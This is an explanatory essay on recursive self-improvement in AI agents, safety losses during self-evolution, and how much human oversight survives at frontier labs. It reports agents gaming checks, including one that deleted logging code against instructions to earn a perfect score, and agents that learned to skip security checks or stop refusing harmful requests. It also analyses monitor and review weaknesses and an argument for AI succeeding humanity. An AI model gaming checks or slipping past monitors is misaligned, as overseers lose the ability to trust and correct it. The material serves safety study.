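A side experiment produced a clear case of cheating. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, with invented test results, instead of running the tool, and the researchers set the system to fix this. Real tool calls left special markers in the log, and a checker treated the same markers in the model's own text as signs of a fake call. One line of agents learned to detect and remove false reports, and its best member scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored 2 after only two changes by deleting the code that logged the markers,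 despite an instruction to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the checker could no longer detect it.

Selecting agents by score would favor the second one. The researchers hid the checker's code from the agents and report that cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code therefore helps, but an agent can still defeat a checker without seeing its code.

### The successors

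In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that a parent agent used to choose its next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. On the coding benchmark Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the old one. To test whether a better way of improving would carry over to another subject, they evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had them build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds these graders typically reached an accuracy of 0.63, while graders built with the unevolved procedure typically stayed at zero. Part of that gap arose simply because the starting grader gave answers in the wrong format and so scored zero. But the evolved procedures had also gained useful features, such as recording which changes had worked. People still controlled the tasks and the scoring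 and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

Other successors alter different parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The objective stays fixed for a period and is then updated. This allows progress in work that no fixed benchmark measures adequately, such as writing papers, but it also removes a fixed point of comparison. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a benchmark can record every accepted update and still miss drift, because the criterion that selected the updates may also have changed.

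Agents can learn an unsafe habit even from a fixed benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) gave Hyperagents programming tasks in which skipping a check on a website's security certificate was legitimate. The evolved agents also skipped the check in ten new tasks where it should have stayed on. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, add that the habit persisted when the agents evolved further on a clean benchmark. Agents that had evolved only on the clean benchmark wrote safe code in every new task, so self-modification alone did not cause the fault.

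### Measured losses

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the first broad study of the problem, *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong without an attacker, and they tested agents before and after changes to weights, memory and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The table gives three of the largest effects. The figures for SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, appear in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

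| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each request and combined them. But when the request was harmful, the combining step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous.

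Shao and colleagues also tested models trained by Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between setting itself programming tasks and solving them. Every such model they tested became less safe, although the self-set tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. The Absolute Zero paper reported an "uh-oh moment", when a version built on a Llama model wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting humans. The measured decline in safety is more informative than this one passage, which is poor evidence that the model aims to outsmart humans.

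An agent's memory of past interactions could suddenly make it less safe. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

Across eight models, the study found that agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of tests in which they made a tool and later reused it. There was no earlier, safer version to compare them with, so the figure does not measure a loss of safety and may reflect ordinary carelessness about security.

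*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of memory. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful requests without the stored experience and 50 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 23 per cent. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three tests, although a six-point rise in one model could be noise on its own.

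Longer prompts alone can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 per cent, almost its starting level, so the content of the memories was evidently responsible for the change. The memories recorded how to get things done but hardly ever when to stop, and retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe.

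*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving agents with paired copies that could not change themselves. The agents worked as personal assistants and kept their instructions, memory and skills in files, much as OpenClaw does. In 720 final safety tests, the evolved agents failed 316 and the unchanged copies none. These results greatly exaggerate the difference, because an automated search had looked for tasks on which only the evolved agent would fail. Across all the tasks the search tried, the evolved agents failed 32 per cent of the time and the unchanged copies 24 per cent. Even that gap may be somewhat too wide, because the search was aiming for such tasks throughout.

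Changes to tools and skills did the most damage, with failures in 56 per cent of the final tests, compared with 39 per cent for changes to instructions and 37 per cent for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. Evolution also made the agents more useful, and the share of tasks they completed in those tests rose from 36 to 47 per cent.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents also lose abilities they had mastered, through changes to any of the same parts, so the problem is not unique to safety. However, a lost safeguard is harder to notice than a lost ability.

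### Why selection lets safeguards drift

These losses need no hostile intent. Suppose that a system generates ten candidate changes in each generation and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the effects of candidates on the score and on safety follow normal distributions, with no effect on average. The best of ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average in score. The expected change in safety, in standard deviations per generation, is then

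1.54 × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between a change's effect on the score and its effect on safety.

If cautious agents finish slightly fewer tasks, ρ is negative. With ρ at −0.2, safety falls by about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, or about 3 over ten generations. With ρ at zero, selection doesn't affect safety, but chance effects still add up, and after ten generations a typical line has moved about 3 standard deviations up or down. In practice, safety is more likely to fall than rise in a system that starts out safe, because an agent that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests has far more room to get worse than to improve.

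Zhao and colleagues found that the experience that helps an agent finish harmless tasks also makes it more likely to carry out harmful ones, which is consistent with a negative correlation between capability and safety. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a more direct example, in which agents that began aligned moved towards self-interested strategies because those strategies kept earning rewards.

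Including safety in the score makes the correlation positive, but only for what the safety test measures. Anything the test leaves out can still drift. If safety only adds a bonus to the score, a large gain in ability can outweigh a small loss of safety. Making a safety test a condition of acceptance prevents this. With either method, though, an agent can learn to pass the test without being safe. The agent that deleted its markers, for example, got a perfect score on the fault that the researchers wanted to fix.

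People still have a way to intervene. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang observe that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on outside benchmarks to keep improving. Whoever controls the benchmark can decide what counts as an improvement.

### Repairs that worked

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that safeguards can survive. In the study, language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. The original programs were correct but slow, because they checked every time. A typical improvement stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every test and ran faster.

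The researchers then changed the programs' environment so that permission could depend on a grant held elsewhere, which someone could revoke without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission. The original programs and those that a weaker model, Qwen3 Coder, had edited still worked.

A second experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, along with another open-source system. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. The unsafe programs were selected because they kept their high scores from before the rules changed. After the researchers retested the archived programs and updated the scores, no program still in use was unsafe according to the original tests. New combinations of events still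 exposed unsafe behaviour in three of the 48 runs, compared with 25 under the old scores.

Rejecting bad changes was also not enough. If the current program was unsafe and every proposed replacement failed its tests, a system that kept its current program by default went on running the unsafe one. Reverting to the original program solved this, provided that the original still passed the current tests. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original. Across 42 faulty programs, six rounds of editing the faulty version left 14 unsafe, while six rounds of editing the original left one.

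In the main study, fully testing every change produced final programs that were entirely correct and needed more than 43 per cent fewer resources to run, not counting the resources used for testing. Returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests also produced entirely correct programs and a saving of more than 43 per cent on the same measure. At least in this setting, a system could keep most of the benefit of changing itself without giving up the safeguard.

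The setting was favourable, though. Each run began with a correct program, people had defined exactly which actions were permitted, and the models doing the editing never changed. Repairs have been less complete where "safe" has no exact definition:

- Shao and colleagues told the agent with the Qwen3 coding model to treat its memories as references and not as rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.
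- They also gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.
- Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to an agent's memory. This held down the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also began to refuse harmless tasks.
- Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55 per cent of the harmful outputs that came from changed tools and skills, because the fault could sit in a tool's code while the reasoning looked innocent.

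Little of this evidence concerns faults that later versions of a system have already inherited. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a survey of self-evolving agents that found the strongest evidence for screening changes and containing their local effects, and the weakest for repairing inherited faults.

### From small agents to frontier successors

None of these experiments had a frontier model train its own replacement. Most kept the model's weights fixed and changed the files or code around it, and those that changed weights used much smaller models. The findings about memory and tools probably apply fairly directly to frontier models, because people already run those models with memory and tools. The findings about weights are harder to extend, because frontier developers add safety training after each major change, test the result and have people decide whether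 to release it. Most of the experiments on smaller models deliberately left out those steps to see what self-improvement does without them.

Frontier models also have a mixed record, since some faults became rarer from one Claude model to the next while others got worse. People had tested and corrected those models, so their record is limited evidence about successive systems that improve without human help. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats as an open question whether a safety property can persist across such systems when humans have no input into their goals, feedback, updates or actions. Pu and colleagues found that studies of reusable improvement procedures focus on gains in ability and less often check, in the same runs, whether constraints still hold and people can still intervene.

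An experiment could narrow this gap without using a frontier model. A laboratory would take a medium-sized model with good safety training and have AI agents built on it produce a successor, by choosing the training data, writing the training code and running the training inside a sealed environment. The successor would then power the agents that build the next one, for ten generations. The laboratory would start 20 such lines under each of four conditions:

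1. Ability alone decides which successor to keep.
2. A successor must also pass a safety test that the agents can see.
3. A successor must pass a safety test that the agents can't see.
4. People review each successor as well, and may repair it.

A fifth set of lines would use the original model to build every generation, with the same computing budget and the selection rule of the first condition. Pu and colleagues recommend such paired comparisons because they separate the effect of a changed improver from the effect of further training. In every line, an outside team would measure safety with tests not used for selection. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, so that a model could not look safe by refusing everything. The team would plant a known fault, such as skipping certificate checks, in some of the starting models and record whether successors kept it, lost it or passed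 it on in a different form.

If safety fell in the first condition but held in the second and third, the losses in small agents would appear to come from scoring the wrong things, which could be fixed. If successors in the second condition passed the visible test but failed the outside team's tests, gaming would be the larger worry. If safety fell faster in the first condition than in the fifth set, that would suggest that a changed improver makes worse successors than the original would have, a possibility the small studies have hardly tested. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would indicate whether the losses grow or shrink as the improver becomes more capable.

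## What role humans would keep

In a small experiment on self-improvement, people can review every successor and repair the faulty ones. A frontier company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, and its staff may lack the time, knowledge or authority to review and repair them all. Claims about what people would still do there range from facts about today's laboratories to guesses about a distant future.

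| Claim about the human role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People observe open-ended systems and guide them | Observed, on a small scale |
| People review the work and make the main decisions | Observed, though people now review very little |
| People slow development down, so competition removes them | Slowing observed, removal projected |
| People lose influence gradually, without any revolt | Projected |
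| People and AI merge into one system | Speculative |
| AI succeeds humanity, or acts in ways people cannot understand | Speculative |

### Observers and guides

A system is open-ended only relative to an observer, so someone has to choose the observer. Hughes and colleagues argue that, for safety, the observer must be human. They imagine someone reading Wikipedia in order of difficulty. Once the reader's memory is full, they begin to forget earlier articles, and if they forget what a derivative is, they will struggle with the chain rule. An AI system with a larger memory could keep learning, and could judge itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it.

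Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness so that a system people can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for them. They therefore want designers to build systems that explain themselves, teach their observers and flag unexpected results. The best argument for this is that it makes a system more useful as well as safer, because a discovery nobody understands is hard to build on. However, people often use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. A company could likewise profit from a system its staff no longer understood, and keep running it even though it no longer met the definition.

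Guiding a system takes more effort than watching it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose among the products of an open-ended search, change its incentives while it runs, or stop an agent that causes harm. In early experiments, human input made such searches more efficient, but having a person judge every product soon becomes impractical. They want to find out which kinds of input help most, and whether a model of human preferences could provide the rest.

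In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. People did little beyond choosing the problem and deciding how to score the answers. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran tests and shared their findings.

Choosing what to work on still seems to be a human strength. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

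Suppose that a share w of researchers' choices are detours. At face value, the model would then choose better in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all cases. This is more than half only if w is above 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong about two times in three before they did better by leaving the choice to the model. The model's score on detours rose by 13 points in five months, though, so this advantage may not last.

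### Work, review and decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how AI companies are passing their research to AI agents. It divides this handoff into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

Agents now do most of the work. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure quantity, and Anthropic says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

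Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved the result. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any category that Anthropic measured.

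METR's November study of Anthropic supports this reading. According to a summary by Globaia, AI sped up progress there mainly by helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR estimated a twofold acceleration but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

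People have kept most control over decisions. They still set the general direction of research, and senior staff approve large training runs and releases. The best argument for keeping people in this role is that these decisions are few enough to make carefully, and a mistake could be severe or hard to reverse. The main objection is that people may approve whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant had an AI agent secretly assigned to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence by an unknown amount.

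### How much review would be meaningful

Review has moved much further towards AI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. A transcript is the record of what an agent did in a session. The platform must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The share is between

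50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 1 in 1 million

and

50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 2 million.

People also read only one flagged transcript in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues often say that people review "less than 0.01 per cent" of agent activity, which is correct, but Anthropic's rate is at most a hundredth of that figure. These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also check work they have asked agents to do, though usually to see whether it does the job rather than to look for sabotage.

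The number of transcripts humans need to review depends on how rare the fault is, so no single percentage would make review meaningful. If a fault affects one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including it, however many transcripts the company produces, while a sample of 50 has a 5 per cent chance. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 3,000 transcripts would take about 19 people a full working week, which any large developer could afford.

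A single act of sabotage is much harder to find. The chance that a reviewer catches it is

m × s × h,

where m is the chance that the monitor flags it, s the chance that the flagged transcript reaches a person, and h the chance that the person recognises the problem. Suppose that m is 0.9 and h is 0.8. If the company picked 50 of its 100,000 flags at random, s would be 1 in 2,000, and reviewers would catch about one such act in 2,800. To catch half of them, s would have to be about 0.7.

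In practice, AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see any, so the choice is not random. Human review is therefore only as good as that filter, and Anthropic says that it has not tested the filter or its human reviewers extensively. At 15 minutes each, reading every flag would take about 625 full-time reviewers, and reading every transcript would take more than 300,000. A reasonable minimum might be for people to read every flag that suggests serious harm and a few thousand unflagged transcripts chosen at random.

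Review must also lead to action in time. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A sudden rise in flags would cause longer delays. Reviewers who handle 50 flags a week would need almost two years to get through 5,000.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

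Even with enough time, reviewers may have to judge work that they could not have done themselves. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They measure the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a result of 70 recovers half the gap.

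In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the weaker model. But for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, simple training on the weak model's labels usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on people's actual preferences. This is discouraging, because predicting preferences is closer to judging an AI system's behaviour than those language tasks are.

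Anthropic asked its Claude agents to improve this kind of supervision. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The comparison is uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably about ten times as long as the two people. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

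Another approach is to have strong models argue with each other in front of a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge was not allowed to read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. This is good evidence that people can judge a dispute they could not have settled alone. But the debaters could quote passages that software had checked against the story, and the judges could have understood the story if they had been given it.

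The success of oversight varies greatly with the task. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues rated models on four oversight games, using a scale like the one for chess players. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the system it was checking would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debates but only 10 per cent at finding a back door hidden in code. The low figure for code matters because reviewers at AI companies mostly have to check code.

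If people are too weak to supervise AI systems, those systems could also take over the research on supervision. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms. Building the system that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without seeing what came afterwards. He does not object to AI help that keeps people involved, and the Claude agents' project was help of that kind.

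### The human bottleneck

People become a bottleneck when the rest of the work speeds up. As Claude produced more code, Anthropic found that human review was holding up its work, and an automated reviewer now reads every change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait would make a single session up to five times as fast, but the company would gain less because staff can run many sessions at once.

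The incentive to remove people grows as fewer tasks remain for them. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up a share p of the work by a factor k speeds up the whole by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose AI does its share of the work 50 times as fast as people. Automating the first half of the work roughly doubles the overall speed. Once AI does 95 per cent, the work as a whole goes 14.5 times as fast as it did without AI. Automating the last 5 per cent more than triples that speed, to 50 times. If that last 5 per cent is human judgement about safety, a company under pressure has a strong reason to give it up.

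Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall near today's level. AI might do most of the research while people keep setting directions and judging results, which Anthropic thinks is where current trends are leading. Or AI systems might build their successors by themselves, leaving people mainly to check what the systems do. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI system will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is one industry insider's forecast, and AI systems could train their successors without human work while people kept the power to forbid it.

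Whether competition forces companies to go ahead depends partly on how they see the danger. Conitzer models two players, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both. If the two risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does:

- If r is below 0.5, both start and both end up better off.
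- If r is between 0.5 and 1, both start, although both would be better off if neither did.
- If r is above 1, neither has any reason to start.

The result changes if the risks don't add up, for example because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. With r above 1, neither player wants to start alone. But if one starts, the other may as well join in, because holding back no longer prevents the disaster. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would avoid candles if living alone, but would light them if the neighbour already does. He suggests that companies could end up in this situation because they are used to racing one another on less dangerous work.

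A company deciding whether to drop human review faces a similar choice. Competition makes dropping it likely only if companies think the danger is modest or that their rivals have already dropped it. Governments can also change the incentives. Airlines could save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two, so no airline falls behind by paying for the second.

### Losing influence without a revolt

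People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the same jobs, institutions will need people less, even if every AI system does exactly as its owner asks.

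The strongest part of this argument is that each step can make sense for whoever takes it, even if nobody wants the overall result. A company that replaces its analysts with AI saves money, and a ministry that uses AI to draft rules works faster. The losses can also reinforce one another, for example when companies that employ few people lobby a government that depends on those companies for most of its taxes.

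The main objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and often receive generous treatment from governments. But they live in societies that still need most of their other citizens. The argument is therefore a projection about conditions that no society has experienced. The early signs are small. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask one another for help with minor problems and now ask Claude, and called each request "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who stop helping one another may also lose track of what their colleagues are doing.

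### Partners and successors

Some writers reject the idea that people must either control AI or lose to it. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017), by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, treats intelligence as a process in which agents, their goals and the boundaries between them take shape. On this view, people and machines might become parts of one larger system in which it would make little sense to ask which of them was in charge. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has drawn on this idea and expects some people to choose to merge with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces.

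The best evidence for partnership comes from ordinary work. In a study of how people use its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent did more good work when workers brought more understanding to it. This is cooperation between a person and a tool, so it gives little reason to expect the two to merge. A merged system might also leave its human part with little influence. If the artificial part thought a thousand times faster, the human part could become a bottleneck.

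Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. He reasons that no single authority can stop the research, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build systems more intelligent than humans, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most power over time. He therefore thinks people should see such systems as their offspring and take some pride in them.

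The last step in this argument is the weakest. The most intelligent people rarely run governments or companies, because power also depends on laws, property and allies. Even if succession were inevitable, it might not be good. Parents usually hope their children will share some of their values and live worthwhile lives. Nobody knows whether an AI successor would do either, or even be conscious.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that agents might do well to outgrow their incentives, as people outgrew evolution's. They discuss the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. Such a machine could understand that its goal was trivial and still pursue it. An agent that could question its goal might stop, but it might also replace a good goal with a bad one, since, as they note, high intelligence seems compatible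 with almost any goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ignored their instructions, and pursued a better score instead. Until people can tell whether an agent is abandoning a bad goal or a good one, giving agents more freedom to question their goals also means accepting more risk.

### Three levels of outcome

Conitzer thinks people disagree about the human role partly because they imagine different outcomes. At an AI safety event in October 2026, his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had three levels of outcome in mind:

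1. AI becomes a much stronger version of today's systems. It breaks into computers and proves theorems with ease, but acts mainly in the digital world.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. AI understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp. They see things change around them without knowing what is really happening.

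At the first two levels, people could still understand a plan and object to it, if they had time. At the third, they could not give a useful opinion even if the AI asked for one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference between dinner and a walk, but it knows nothing about either country, and even after the move it will barely understand what has happened.

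One reply is that human intelligence is universal, so people could eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer doubts this and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of human intuition. He imagines an alien that can predict the outcome of any experiment in ordinary mechanics but could never think of the wheel. Similarly, people can predict the results of quantum experiments but may not be able to see what the theory makes possible.

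Unlike the dog, people can write things down, divide a problem among thousands of specialists and ask for a simpler explanation. But even if they could eventually understand any idea, an explanation that takes 50 years to follow would not help them make a decision due this week. Speed alone could therefore put people in the dog's position.

People could still report how their lives were going. A patient who knows no chemistry can give a doctor useful information by saying that a drug causes headaches. Such feedback comes only after a change takes effect, so it works for changes that people can reverse.

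All three levels assume that self-improvement takes off, which may not happen. If it does, Conitzer knows of no good way to tell which level would follow. Anthropic expects ordinary life to change more slowly than research even after full automation, because greater intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. Conitzer says this scenario does not sound like the third level, and perhaps not even the second.

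### Signs that human direction is real

If staff approve 98 per cent of what their agents propose, the agents may be excellent or the staff may not be paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many of them staff reject. Airport security in the United States already does something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of baggage scanners. If staff rejected 80 per cent of the planted proposals and 5 per cent of the sound ones, they would be using their own judgement. If they rejected 10 per cent of both, their approval would give no indication of whether a proposal was sound.

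Planted flaws can also test the whole chain of monitors and reviewers. Apollo Research has run such tests on the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. The tests need to be fairly large. If a company caught 45 of 50 planted flaws, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. The miss rate in ordinary work may also be higher than in the test, because people are more careful when they suspect they are being tested.

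It would help to compare what people decide with and without an AI recommendation. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail after a program labels the defendant high-risk. The judge has the final say but might never go against the label. A court could have judges record a provisional decision before they see the label, then check how often they change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. An AI company could do the same with decisions about releasing a model.

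Outsiders with enough access can check whether a company's judgement is sound. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its employees (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The arrangement has already led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

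Company-wide averages can hide a loss of human direction in some projects. If Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people involved throughout. Or it might lead every task in a quarter of the projects, and those could be running with little human direction. A company could test such a project by ordering its agents to abandon a line of research they had recommended and having people check a month later whether the work had stopped.

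## What follows for safety design

People can test whether they still direct AI agents by ordering them to drop a line of research. Their ability to enforce the order depends on how they built the agents and what safeguards they put around them. Designers can leave out one of the properties that make a system hard to control, or they can keep all of these properties and limit how the system changes, how novel its outputs are or how much damage it can do. Governments can also set limits that apply to every company.

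### Leaving out a property

If full control of a general superintelligence is impossible, the simplest response is not to build one. Yampolskiy has urged developers to build narrow tools instead. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists around the world, and it can't write an email or break into a company's computers. But each new problem needs its own narrow system and data, and some work, such as running a research project, is hard to divide into narrow tasks.

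Narrow systems can still be dangerous, because narrowness limits unforeseen abilities but does little to prevent misuse of the intended ones. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the model had generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. This outcome was predictable, because the researchers had deliberately selected for toxicity.

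People who worry mainly about self-improvement would rather build systems that cannot change. Developers can freeze a model's weights, make its tools read-only and erase its memory after each task, so that the system in use is the one they tested. A frozen system repeats its mistakes until its developers release a new version. Freezing is also easy to undo, because a user can give the model a file of notes to read before each task. Freezing also prevents only some failures. In the widest comparison by Das and colleagues, copies that could not change still failed about a quarter of the time.

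In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, and other researchers proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. The system could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another agent's next action would do harm.

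Suppose that an agent wants to run a clean-up script on a company's servers. The theory that the script removes only temporary files has a probability of 0.95, and on that theory the chance of harm is 0.001. The theory that it also deletes the backups has a probability of 0.05, and on that theory the chance of harm is 0.8. The guardrail's estimate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.041.

With a limit of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the script. A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would have estimated 0.001 and let the script run.

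Scientist AI needs a lot of computing power to average over many theories, and because it only answers questions, it will lose business to agents that complete tasks. Someone can also easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what a capable agent would do next and carrying out each answer. Even if nobody does this, people might act on answers they don't understand. Conitzer compares this to the film *Contact*, in which people build a machine from alien plans without knowing the science behind it. So far, the case for Scientist AI rests more on argument than on results from large systems.

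### Limiting what can change

Other designers keep self-improvement but hold part of the system still. Ben Goertzel's GOLEM, a design from 2010, wraps a fixed program around a changeable one. The fixed program runs a cycle:

1. A searcher proposes new programs that could run the system.
2. A predictor estimates what each of them would bring about in the world.
3. A goal evaluator scores those outcomes against the original goal.
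4. The fixed program installs the candidate with the best expected score.

Goertzel's system may also replace its searcher and predictor, but a fixed tester first checks how well a new predictor would have forecast past events. Goertzel wanted the system to be "steadfast", meaning it either keeps its original goal or stops acting. It needs only good estimates, rather than the proofs a Gödel machine requires, so it would reject fewer real improvements.

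The design then depends almost entirely on the predictor. A predictor that fits the past can fail in situations created by the system's own growth, when its estimates matter most. A steadfast system also keeps any mistake in its original goal. Goertzel considered protecting the fixed parts in hardware, and argued informally that the system would not be motivated to change them anyway. Nobody has tried the design on a capable system.

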